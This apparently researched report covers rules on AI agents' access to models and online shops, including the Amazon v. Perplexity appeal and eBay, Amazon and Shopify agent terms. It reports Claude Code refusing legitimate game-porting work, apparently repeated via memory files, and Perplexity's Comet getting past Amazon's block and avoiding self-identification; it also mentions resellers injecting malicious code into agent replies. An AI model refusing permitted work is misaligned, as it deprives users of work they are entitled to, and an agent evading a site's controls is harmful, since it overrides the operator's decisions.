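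Anthropic also restricts access by ownership, under a rule it announced on 8 October 2026 and put into force on 12 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), the rule bars the use of Claude in regions Anthropic does not support, and by companies that have their headquarters or legal seat in such a region or whose majority owners or controllers are there. Anthropic called the rule a clarification of its existing policy. An agent maker in Singapore could therefore lose access to Claude by selling a majority stake to a Chinese investor, and its users would then lose their Claude-based agent wherever they lived.

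EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic may ask individual subscribers for a government ID and a selfie after it detects unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region such as China. Users reported inconsistent results. One passed a check on 31 October, faced another on 12 November and then lost the account, while others kept their access after showing Chinese passports. These are individual reports, and Anthropic had published no totals by 12 November. The rule depends on where people live and who controls a company, so a passport alone should not decide access.

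In the remaining case, users kept their access but the agent stopped doing some of its work. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude Code began refusing requests from game developers in late October 2026. One of them owns Conflict Simulations LLC, which makes digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. The developer wrote that Claude Code began receiving "a server-side instruction" to refuse such work around 27 October. Anthropic's support bot replied that the policy covered all customers without exception. The developer appealed and asked for a way to verify professional projects.

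Anthropic had not announced any change by 1 November, and Claude Code's changelog did not mention one, so the cause was hard to establish. The developer said the sessions kept doing the work after the instruction had supposedly arrived, and refused only once the developer asked Claude whether the rule applied. New sessions on the same code then refused as well. One commenter suggested that the refusal might have been recorded in the project's memory files or version history, causing later sessions to repeat it. Another argued that the work was no different from any other reverse-engineered copy unless the rights holders had asked for it.

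Constantin also describes developers whose security work on their own games set off Claude Code's separate safeguards against hacking. A user in this position can't easily tell whether the cause is a new policy, an old safeguard or a faulty memory file. Users would have the same problem if a shopping agent stopped buying some type of product.

### Safety, money and who gets approved

OpenAI presents its approval rule as a safety measure, starting with the need to trace abuse. According to Huxiu, the announcement distinguishes safeguards trained into the model from those around it, such as monitoring and investigation. The trained safeguards still apply when another service passes on the model, but monitoring works much less well when a router sends thousands of people's requests through one key. Someone whom OpenAI has banned can also regain access through a service that doesn't check who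 its users are.

Many unofficial resellers of model access use account pools, which are large collections of accounts that Huxiu traces mainly to theft, leaks and discounted subscriptions. They charge 5% to 30% of the official price, so work that officially costs $670 would cost about $34 to $200.

Buyers may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a paper that Huxiu summarises, compared official APIs with unofficial ones and found performance gaps of up to 47.21%. It also checked whether answers came from the model the seller named, and 45.83% of these fingerprint tests failed. Another paper, *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid resellers and 400 free ones. Nine injected malicious code into replies, 17 tried to use Amazon cloud credentials planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. Agents that do whatever a reply tells them are especially exposed to such attacks.

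These findings are a good reason to avoid unofficial resellers, but a weaker reason for the approval rule. Sellers who deal in stolen accounts were already breaking OpenAI's terms and are unlikely to apply for approval. The rule helps against them mainly by giving buyers an official alternative.

The last safety argument is about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A router handles outputs in bulk, which makes it a convenient place to collect them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on the day the approval rule took effect, treats distillation as a safety problem. According to the usage policies, copying can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. But OpenAI bans distillation only for models intended as "alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. That wording also protects OpenAI's sales, since a dangerous capability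 would be just as dangerous in a model that did not compete with OpenAI.

OpenAI has commercial reasons to control these services, since account pools undercut its prices and routers make it easy to leave for a rival. Huxiu argues that OpenAI prefers approving routers to banning them because they reach customers it cannot easily serve itself and will now do some of its policing. The article acknowledges that this is partly speculation, but routers do handle large sums. OpenRouter had annual revenue of more than $50 million in May 2026. If all of that came from its 5.5% fee, its customers were spending roughly $900 million a year on models. Stripe, the payments company, announced in August that it was buying OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion.

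OpenAI would often make the same decision for safety reasons as for commercial ones, so most approvals and refusals will be weak evidence of its motives. The table shows where the two motives should lead to different decisions.

| Type of service | If safety decides | If commercial interest decides |
|---|---|---|
| Charges full price and can identify its users | Approve | Approve |
| Sells access from pooled or stolen accounts | Refuse | Refuse |
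| Charges full price but keeps its users anonymous | Refuse | Approve |
| Buys access lawfully, sells it at a discount and can identify its users | Approve | Refuse, or insist on higher prices |
| Can identify its users but belongs to a rival model company | Approve, if it can rule out copying | Refuse |

OpenRouter fits the first row, except that its customers can easily switch to a rival. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched b.ai in May 2026, and the service had more than two million users by July. It would probably fail on both counts, because it advertises anonymous payment and sells at subsidised prices.

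EasyRouter would be a better test. Fu Sheng, the chief executive of the Chinese software company Cheetah Mobile, launched it on the same day as b.ai, with 15% off more than 40 models. Fu says it connects to them through official channels. If EasyRouter can trace its users, OpenAI would find it hard to explain a refusal on safety grounds. Outsiders would need to know OpenAI's reasons to judge a refusal, and Huxiu found no detail in the announcement on how OpenAI will decide.

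## Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity's shopping agent

An agent that has a model still needs access to the shop's site. Amazon sued to block Perplexity's shopping agent under the CFAA, the law on unauthorised access to computers that Whyte did not have to apply in the Bidder's Edge case. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled that Amazon would probably lose that claim. The judges reasoned that the shopper using the agent, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to address the CFAA and AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

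### How Comet's Assistant shops

Perplexity released its browser, Comet, in 2025. It runs on the user's computer, like Google Chrome, but has an optional agent, the Assistant. According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and follows the instructions the servers return for moving around the site.

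Suppose the shoe buyer from the first example uses Comet. The browser asks Amazon for a page of running shoes, and Amazon sends the page to the buyer's computer. The Assistant sends a picture of the page to Perplexity, whose servers send back an instruction to click the size 42 filter. The browser then asks Amazon for the filtered page. Amazon receives both requests from the buyer's home connection, under the buyer's login. Perplexity sees what Amazon showed the buyer, but its servers never contact Amazon's.

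The judges took their clearest account of this arrangement from a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed jointly with Mozilla and three other organisations (EFF, 2026). According to the brief, the Assistant may also send Perplexity "any potentially relevant browsing history".

According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon's complaint alleges that in November 2024 an earlier Perplexity tool, "Buy with Pro", placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed, some of them with Prime membership, making Perplexity, rather than the shopper, Amazon's customer. Comet uses the shopper's own account, which made it much easier for Perplexity to argue that it only supplied a tool.

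### The missing user-agent string

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, that the company's AI products could not use its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's account of what followed. Dmitry Shevelenko, a Perplexity executive, said Comet was not "agentic", although the company's marketing described it that way. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained to Srinivas twice in September. On 31 October its lawyers sent a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), in which they accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently".

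Much of the dispute was about the user-agent string, which a browser sends to identify itself to websites. Amazon objected that Comet identified itself as Chrome even when the Assistant was operating the browser. Many browsers send Chrome's string because they, like Comet, are built on Chrome's open-source code. Amazon wanted Comet to send a different string when a user had switched the Assistant on, but Perplexity chose not to.

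Smith points out that such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon had already refused permission, so an honest string would have meant no access, which gave Perplexity an obvious reason to leave it out. Amazon also had a fair grievance, since it could not tell when someone was breaking a rule it had made about its own site.

The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant. The appeals court mentioned this dispute in a footnote but did not resolve it. The dispute did not affect the question that decided the appeal, but it could matter for Amazon's other claims, because keeping the string a browser has always sent is easier to defend than changing it to get around a block.

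### From the injunction to the appeal

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues in the federal district court in San Francisco and asks for a preliminary injunction |
| 9 March 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney grants the injunction |
| By 2 April 2026 | The Ninth Circuit suspends it until the appeal is over |
| 11 June 2026 | The two sides argue the appeal in Seattle |
| 4 August 2026 | Three judges cancel the injunction and return the case to Chesney |
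| 18 August 2026 | Amazon asks for a rehearing before 11 judges |
| 10 September 2026 | The Ninth Circuit refuses |
| 21 September 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint |

A preliminary injunction is a temporary order that lasts while the two sides fight the case. Chesney indicated at the hearing that the decision was close, but ruled for Amazon. Her order barred the agent from Amazon's site and told Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained there, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. She delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit, which suspended the order for the rest of the appeal. The ban therefore seems never to have affected Comet's users.

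On appeal, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). Perplexity called Amazon's reading of the CFAA an "alarming expansion" (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case*). At the hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban under a law written decades before such agents existed (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

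### Why "access" decided the case

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to protect government and financial computers from hackers. In 1996 it extended the law to any "protected computer", a term that covers computers used in interstate commerce and so includes a web shop's servers. The CFAA is a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it. Under the provision Amazon relied on, a company must show that the defendant

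1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. had no authorisation to do so, or went beyond it,
3. obtained information by doing so,
4. obtained it from a protected computer, and
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

In a short order, Chesney found strong evidence for Amazon. Perplexity had users' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's, and The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* explains that she did not treat the users' permission as a substitute for Amazon's. Private account information had gone to Perplexity's servers. Amazon's staff had also spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, a loss of well over $5,000.

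Under that way of counting losses, any large shop could reach the $5,000 required by the fifth element by paying engineers to keep an agent out, even if the agent had damaged nothing. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on this point. It decided that Amazon would probably fail on the first element, access, so it did not need to consider the others.

To reach that conclusion, the judges first reasoned that the Assistant cannot itself break the CFAA because it is software. The act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and in federal law that word covers people and companies. The judges then asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court defines access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a file or database. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions to it. The judges held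 that neither activity amounted to entering Amazon's servers, which the user had entered with the Assistant's help.

Amazon also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), and the judges rejected that claim for the same reason, though their reasoning here is less developed. The law applies to anyone who accesses a computer without permission or "causes" someone or something else to access it. Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant's clicks, so Amazon could plausibly argue that Perplexity causes the access even if the user carries it out. Smith accepted that the state law might define access more broadly, but answered in a single paragraph that the user was still the person responsible.

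### Three earlier cases

The definition of access comes from *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a Georgia police sergeant had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even for an improper reason. The decision encouraged courts to read the law as a ban on entering computer systems without authorization rather than on misusing access already granted.

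Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016), from the Ninth Circuit itself. Power Ventures ran a site that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, its users let it send messages to their Facebook friends. Power Ventures continued after Facebook ordered it to stop, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under the resulting rule, a platform can withdraw a third party's permission even if users have willingly shared their logins. The court compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw that person out despite the friend's permission.

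Perplexity's conduct looks similar to Power Ventures'. It had its users' permission and carried on after receiving a formal demand to stop. Smith answered that the 2016 court had concentrated on authorisation and assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. Smith writes that the two cases differ "in several respects" but spells out only this one. They also differ technically, because Facebook had tried to block Power Ventures' own network addresses, whereas Comet's requests come from the shopper's address. The 2016 rule therefore still applies to any company whose own machines access a platform after the platform has told the company to stay out.

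Perplexity relied on *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd.* (2022), a decision by a federal district court in California. BrandTotal offered a browser extension that recorded what Facebook showed people during normal use and sent the data to BrandTotal. The judge held that collecting data Facebook had already delivered to a user's computer did not count as accessing Facebook's servers. That reasoning fits Comet's screenshots well but not its clicks, because BrandTotal's extension never navigated Facebook for anyone. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the Assistant appeared to do more than collect data passively, so it had no close precedent for the clicks, the most important part of the case.

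### Who decides to visit the shop?

Amazon criticized this gap in its request for a rehearing. If a user types "order paper towels" without naming a shop, Perplexity's "reasoning layer" may send the Assistant to Amazon, where it uses the shopper's saved login and clicks through to the order. According to MediaPost, Amazon wrote that "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions".

This is a good argument against saying that the user always chooses to enter Amazon, but it is less convincing as an argument that Perplexity enters instead. Someone who sends a human assistant out for paper towels has usually authorised a visit to any suitable shop, and pays for the towels from their own account. Amazon's argument would be weaker still if the order named Amazon or the user confirmed the shop before the agent bought anything. But the judges never worked through the case of a vague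 order, and much of a personal agent's appeal is that users can give it vague orders.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. It argued that the judges had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Amazon also argued that the judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that the ruling should not "occupy the field" while so little other case law existed, as *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (Mealey's, 2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

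Other critics thought Chesney had made the larger mistake. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, a guest post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, McCarthy (2026) recalls describing her order as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. The EFF welcomed the appeal ruling as a "commonsense technical interpretation" of the law.

In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), the law professor Orin Kerr argued that access to a password-protected account is unauthorised under the CFAA when it is not by the account holder or the account holder's agent. Under that test, a court would ask whether the Assistant was doing what its user wanted. It would not have to trace which computer contacted Amazon, and an order for paper towels would be easy to classify. But the test conflicts with *Power Ventures*, where Facebook could overrule its users' consent, and a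 three-judge Ninth Circuit panel normally cannot overturn an earlier decision of that court.

### The shopper's own exposure

The judges' second reason for reading "access" narrowly was the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The rule matters in civil cases too, because courts give the CFAA's words the same meaning in a lawsuit as in a prosecution. Smith wrote that even if Amazon's interpretation was reasonable, it was new and went far beyond the law's purpose of preventing hacking.

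If Perplexity committed an offence each time the Assistant entered Amazon, a user who asked it to might also be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. The judges doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for using a browser's shopping feature.

This may be the most useful part of the ruling for people who use personal agents, because it does not depend on how Comet sends its data. A shopper whose agent runs on a remote server is no more like a hacker than one who uses Comet. But the same argument could have applied to the Facebook users who let Power Ventures message their friends, and Power Ventures still lost.

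### Amazon's evidence of harm

To get a preliminary injunction, Amazon had to show that it had a good legal claim, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money could not put right, that fairness between the companies favoured a ban, and that a ban was in the public interest. Much of Chesney's reasoning on the last three points relied on the CFAA violation she thought likely. Once the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim, Amazon needed independent evidence for those points, and the judges found little.

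Amazon's witnesses stated that the Assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations". The court accepted that losing customers or their goodwill can justify an injunction, but contrasted Amazon's position with an earlier case in which US customs had held up goods already promised to a company's new customers, who would certainly not have received their orders. Amazon could show only that some people might have a worse experience on its site, and those people had chosen to use the Assistant and might blame it rather than Amazon.

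The security evidence had similar problems. Amazon cited several researchers who had found risks in Comet. Perplexity replied that it had dealt with those risks and that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the risks in the expert's statement involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. The judges found that Amazon had not shown enough of a threat to its own store to justify a ban before trial, though they did not conclude that Comet was safe.

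They also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice" and burden Perplexity, which had spent large sums on the product. Both points depended on Amazon's legal claim being weak, so a stronger claim could change the balance.

### An agent that runs on its maker's servers

The ruling covers one product and rests on the evidence available at an early stage of the case. The judges said that they were not setting general rules for agents, and that a company might "exercise control" over its agent in a way that means the company itself enters a shop's servers. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The ruling binds federal courts only in the Ninth Circuit's nine states, so a shop could bring the same claim in New York or Texas.

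A hosted agent such as ChatGPT Agent is the obvious next test case. The table compares it with Comet on the facts that mattered in the appeal.

| Fact | Comet | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Computer that sends requests to the shop | The user's | OpenAI's |
| Computer that receives the shop's pages | The user's | OpenAI's |
| Account | The user's | The user's, opened in OpenAI's browser |
| Person who starts the errand | The user | The user |

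A shop could argue that OpenAI's servers enter the shop's servers by communicating with them directly. OpenAI would then lack the most important technical fact in Perplexity's favour. If the shop had also sent OpenAI a formal demand to stop, the dispute would look much more like *Power Ventures*.

OpenAI could reply that it only lends the user a computer. An employee who logs in to Amazon through a remote desktop is still the one visiting the site, even though the requests come from the employer's data centre. The rule of lenity would also help OpenAI. But the Ninth Circuit defined access as entering a computer system, and a company whose own machines exchange data with a system will find it harder to deny having entered it. Hosted agents therefore have much weaker protection than Comet, and their makers would be unwise to ignore a demand to stop.

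Under the Ninth Circuit's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, where the browser runs matters more than whether the agent identifies itself. This favours local agents, which shops find hardest to recognise because they can pass for their users, over the cloud-based ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests.

The ruling also matters to model companies. When OpenClaw runs on a home computer and uses Claude to operate a shop's site, Anthropic's servers receive the screenshots and return the instructions, as Perplexity's do for Comet. If that exchange had counted as access, a shop might have been able to sue the model company as well as the agent's maker. Model companies would then have had a strong reason to make their models refuse to use the site of any shop that objected.

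### Terms of service

According to the opinion's fifth footnote, Amazon can still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Amazon may not be able to treat Perplexity as a hacker, but it can tell customers not to use agents and act against those who do, even if they don't know about the dispute.

Amazon soon relied on those terms against another agent, Meta's new assistant Muse. On 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse, Amazon imposed a technical block, which needs no court order. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the pop-up that Muse's users saw, which said the agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

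### Each company's case outside the CFAA

Amazon argues publicly that agents should identify themselves and accept a shop's decision about whether to admit them. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared them to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which sell tickets for airlines. The comparison suits "Buy with Pro", where Perplexity placed the orders through its own accounts, but it suits Comet less well because the shopper still buys directly from Amazon with an Amazon account.

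Amazon argued in its complaint that Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick", Insurance Journal (2025) reports. It also said that Comet put customers' data at risk and gave them a "significantly degraded" shopping experience, according to CX Dive. An agent may miss a cheaper offer or a faster delivery, but people can judge that for themselves and stop using it, so poor shopping is a weak reason for Amazon to make the choice for them. Security is a better reason, since an agent hijacked by prompt injection could do damage that its user would notice only later.

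Perplexity presented the case as one about the right to have help. In a blog post on the day of the lawsuit, it wrote that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The post argued that easier shopping would bring Amazon more sales but threaten its advertising, and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results". An agent looking for the cheapest suitable pair of shoes has little reason to stop at a sponsored listing. On appeal, Perplexity added that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools from competition (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon had launched its own agents in 2025, and it disputed that advertising was its reason for suing.

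These motives are plausible, but the privacy concerns remain. Perplexity stressed that Comet stores login details "only in your device, never on Perplexity's servers". But an Amazon account holds more than a password. If the Assistant takes a screenshot of an address form or a list of past orders, that information goes to Perplexity even though the password stays on the user's device.

Trade groups and campaigners filed briefs on both sides. The National Retail Federation and Airlines for America backed Amazon. Retailers and airlines want to decide which intermediaries may sell their goods or tickets, and they can't do that if an agent looks like an ordinary customer. A defeat for Perplexity would have let them use a federal law, one that carries criminal penalties, against uninvited agents.

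The EFF and Mozilla supported Perplexity on the technical question of which computer connects to which. Mozilla, a browser maker, had its own interest because a broad definition of access might also have covered other browser features that act for a user. Perplexity cited Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide where to go. That difference is real, but it is shrinking as browsers add agents.

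In a joint brief, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argued that journalists and researchers need automated tools to study large platforms and hold them to account (ACLU, 2026). Some of those tools collect information through the accounts of willing users. If a platform could make their use a federal offence by sending a letter, it could shut down unwelcome investigations. This is a strong objection to using the CFAA in this way, but it has less force against a narrower contract claim, which carries no threat of prison.

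### Amazon's new claims

Amazon went back to Chesney's court on 21 September with an amended complaint that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Constantin reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The appeal judges limited their ruling to the evidence before them, and a central part of that evidence was that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. If Amazon can prove that they do, or that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the judges understood, it can ask Chesney to reconsider the CFAA claim.

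Comet's handling of data has led to a separate class action against Perplexity. Chen (2026), in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, reported on 30 November that the case concerns whether a setting meant to control access to a user's browsing history works.

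## eBay's ban on agents that buy without human review

The Ninth Circuit's ruling left shops free to set rules for agents in their contracts with customers. eBay had already done so on 20 January 2026, when it posted a new User Agreement that lists AI shopping agents among the tools people may not use on its site without permission. The agreement took effect for existing users on 20 February.

### What eBay forbids

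eBay's old agreement already barred robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of access for any purpose without eBay's permission. Morton (2026) compares the old and new versions in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*. The new one adds as examples "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" (programs run by a large language model) and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

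Despite the last example, human review does not make an agent acceptable. The list opens with the words "including, without limitation", so its examples do not narrow the general ban. If an agent finds the running shoes on eBay, puts them in the basket and leaves the user to review and place the order, a bot driven by a language model has still used the site, so the user needs eBay's permission. The user also needs permission for an agent that only searches. The new wording therefore changed little in law. It mainly makes it harder for a user to argue that the clause covers only scrapers.

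The clause sets no criteria for permission, but eBay's other decisions suggest who gets it. Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) describes a robots.txt file for eBay's shopping carts that disallowed every automated agent except Google's shopping bot. eBay later disallowed bots from Perplexity, Anthropic, Amazon and a few others in its main robots.txt file. Yet in January 2025 it had announced that it would help test Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, and Value Added Resource's *eBay Encourages Buyers & Sellers To Use AI For The Holidays* quotes eBay as saying it was working with OpenAI to open its inventory to outside agents. eBay seems to admit only companies it has an arrangement with. The e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that every other retailer would do the same.

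eBay has revised the agreement since February. Morton (2026), in *eBay User Agreement Update June 2026*, lists new terms on livestreams, shipping and arbitration, in force from 28 June, and no change to the agent clause. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), part of a service that tracks companies' terms, logs another edit on 13 September that added two sentences and modified one. The February wording probably still applies, although an edit of that size could have touched it.

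### Amazon's and Shopify's rules

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) has a separate section on agents, which it defines as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. An agent must put "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string of every request. It must not imitate human typing or browsing, or try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. If asked whether it is a person or a computer, it must answer truthfully. None of these rules requires human review. Even an agent that follows them all must leave if Amazon asks, and Amazon may limit any agent at its "sole discretion". The version of 14 August 2026 keeps this section, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026).

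Shopify hosts online stores for independent merchants, so its default settings reach many shops. In July 2025 it added a notice to the stores' robots.txt files that began "Checkouts are for humans". Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025) quotes the rest, which rules out scraping, buy-for-me agents and "any end-to-end flow that completes payment without a final review step". eBay later used very similar wording. Shopify's notice directs developers to its official Checkout Kit. PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents* reports that Ilya Grigorik, an adviser to Shopify's chief executive, said the notice "doesn't add or remove any rules for bots or agents".

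By 2026 Shopify's stores also had agents.md, a file of instructions for agents that covers the process from search to completed order. According to a developer's post on DEV Community, the file requires explicit human approval at checkout.

| What the agent does | eBay | Amazon | Shopify's default rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and compares | Needs permission | Must identify itself and leave if asked; may not collect listings or prices | Allowed through the interface for agents; no scraping |
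| Fills the basket and lets the user approve the order | Needs permission | Must identify itself and leave if asked | Allowed |
| Pays without asking the user | Needs permission | Must identify itself and leave if asked | Not allowed |

### Whom the terms bind

eBay and Amazon can hold their account holders to these terms fairly easily. US courts generally enforce online terms against people who had clear notice of them and showed that they agreed, for example by ticking a box when they opened an account. By contrast, in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms that appeared only behind a link on the shop's pages. A notice in robots.txt would be harder still to enforce against shoppers, because hardly any of them read that file. eBay's own notice threatens legal action "under our User Agreement", so even there it relies on the contract its customers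 accepted.

Blaming the agent does not help the user, because Amazon's customers accept responsibility for "all activities that occur under your account or password", and an agent shops under the customer's login.

The maker's position is less certain. Amazon's agent rules apply to anyone who would "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", which plainly describes Meta and Perplexity, but Amazon can't bind another company just by writing terms that cover it. Amazon would have to show that the maker had accepted the terms, perhaps by opening accounts to test its agent or by using the site after learning of them. In its October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity that the Conditions of Use required Comet's agent to identify itself, but giving Perplexity notice of the terms doesn't establish that it accepted them. The argument would be stronger against the maker of a hosted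 agent, because the maker's own servers visit the shop.

Shopify has a simpler way to hold agent makers to its terms. Its *FAQ about updates to our Partner Program Agreement* lists Checkout Kit developers as a new type of partner under that agreement. A maker who uses the kit therefore has its own contract with Shopify, which Shopify can enforce without involving the shopper.

A shop with no such contract could still sue the maker for inducing customers to break theirs. The requirements vary by state, but the shop usually has to prove that the maker knew of the contract, meant to cause a breach, succeeded, and caused a loss. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues at the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2026) advises retailers to keep records of warning letters, circumvented blocks and business disruption, which would be useful evidence on most of these points.

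Loss would probably be the hardest to prove, since Amazon makes a sale when an agent buys shoes there. The maker could also reply that it sells a general tool and that the customer chose the shop. The Ninth Circuit left tort claims open, so nobody knows yet whether this one would succeed.

### Why the user may pay for the maker's decision

A shop has little reason to seek damages from one shopper over one pair of shoes. It can cancel the order or close the account without going to court, and Amazon's terms allow both "in its sole discretion".

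Since August, Amazon customers who want to challenge the decision must first contact customer service, then file a notice of dispute and negotiate for 60 days, PPC Land reports. After that they can take the claim to individual arbitration. Disputes that qualify can go to small claims court instead. An arbitrator's award sets no precedent, so if one shopper wins the right to use an agent, other shoppers don't gain it. eBay also requires individual arbitration, and only its new users can opt out.

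Amazon asked Meta to withdraw its assistant, Muse, from Amazon's store, and Meta refused. Muse's users then received a warning, and their accounts were at risk. Meta could have ended the dispute by removing Amazon from Muse, but users could only stop using Muse on Amazon.

There seems to be no reported case of Amazon or eBay closing a shopper's account for using an agent. Blocking the agent makes more commercial sense because the shop keeps the customer. But the contract gives the shopper no protection if the shop's interests change.

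### How a shop recognises an agent

Before a shop can enforce any of these rules, it has to detect the agent. The easiest method is robots.txt, a file that a compliant program downloads and checks for its own name before visiting other pages. If the file lists "ChatGPT-User" followed by "Disallow: /", the program with that name should not visit any page on the site.

The shop can set different rules for each of a company's programs if they have separate names. Modern Retail (2025) reports that Amazon first blocked GPTBot, which collects text to train OpenAI's models, and later ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information for ChatGPT. But personal agents often ignore the file.

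The shop's server can also read the user-agent string sent with each request and refuse requests whose string contains, say, "Agent/ShoeFinder". Unlike robots.txt, this stops the request. But the program's maker chooses the string, so an agent can send Chrome's, as Comet does, and a malicious scraper can send the name of an agent that the shop has approved.

Shops therefore look at behaviour too. A script on the page records how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer, while the server measures how fast requests arrive. Software turns these signals into a risk score. Visitors with low scores get through, those with middling scores may face a CAPTCHA or a one-time code, and those with high scores are blocked. Zbyněk Sopuch of the security company Safetica, quoted in E-Commerce Times' *eBay Passes on Agentic Shopping*, says agents are harder to score than older bots because they use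 ordinary browsers and vary their behaviour much as people do.

Even an accurate detector can stop many people when agents are rare. Suppose a shop receives a million visits, 1% of them from agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would stop 9,000 visits by agents and 9,900 by people.

Disabled shoppers are likely to be over-represented among those customers. A blind shopper may use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, and move between headings by keyboard without using the pointer. Voice-control software may click the exact centre of every button. Either can look like bot activity, and a blind shopper can't solve a picture CAPTCHA to prove they're human. The technology analyst Mark Vena warned in E-Commerce Times that platforms risk blocking "legit accessibility tools", but gave no figures on how often this happens.

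The definition of an agent in Amazon's contract could cover voice-control software, which arguably takes "semi-autonomous action" at a person's instruction. Some disabled people may also rely on a shopping agent because the shop's own pages are hard for them to use. None of the three companies' agent rules makes an exception for disabled people.

Web Bot Auth, a standard promoted by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, replaces the claimed name with a cryptographic signature. It works as follows:

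1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other at a known web address.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign details of each request, such as the shop's domain and an expiry time.
3. The shop fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches.

If the signature matches, the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key. A thief could reuse a copied request only until the expiry time. Amazon's terms still require only the text string, which anyone can forge.

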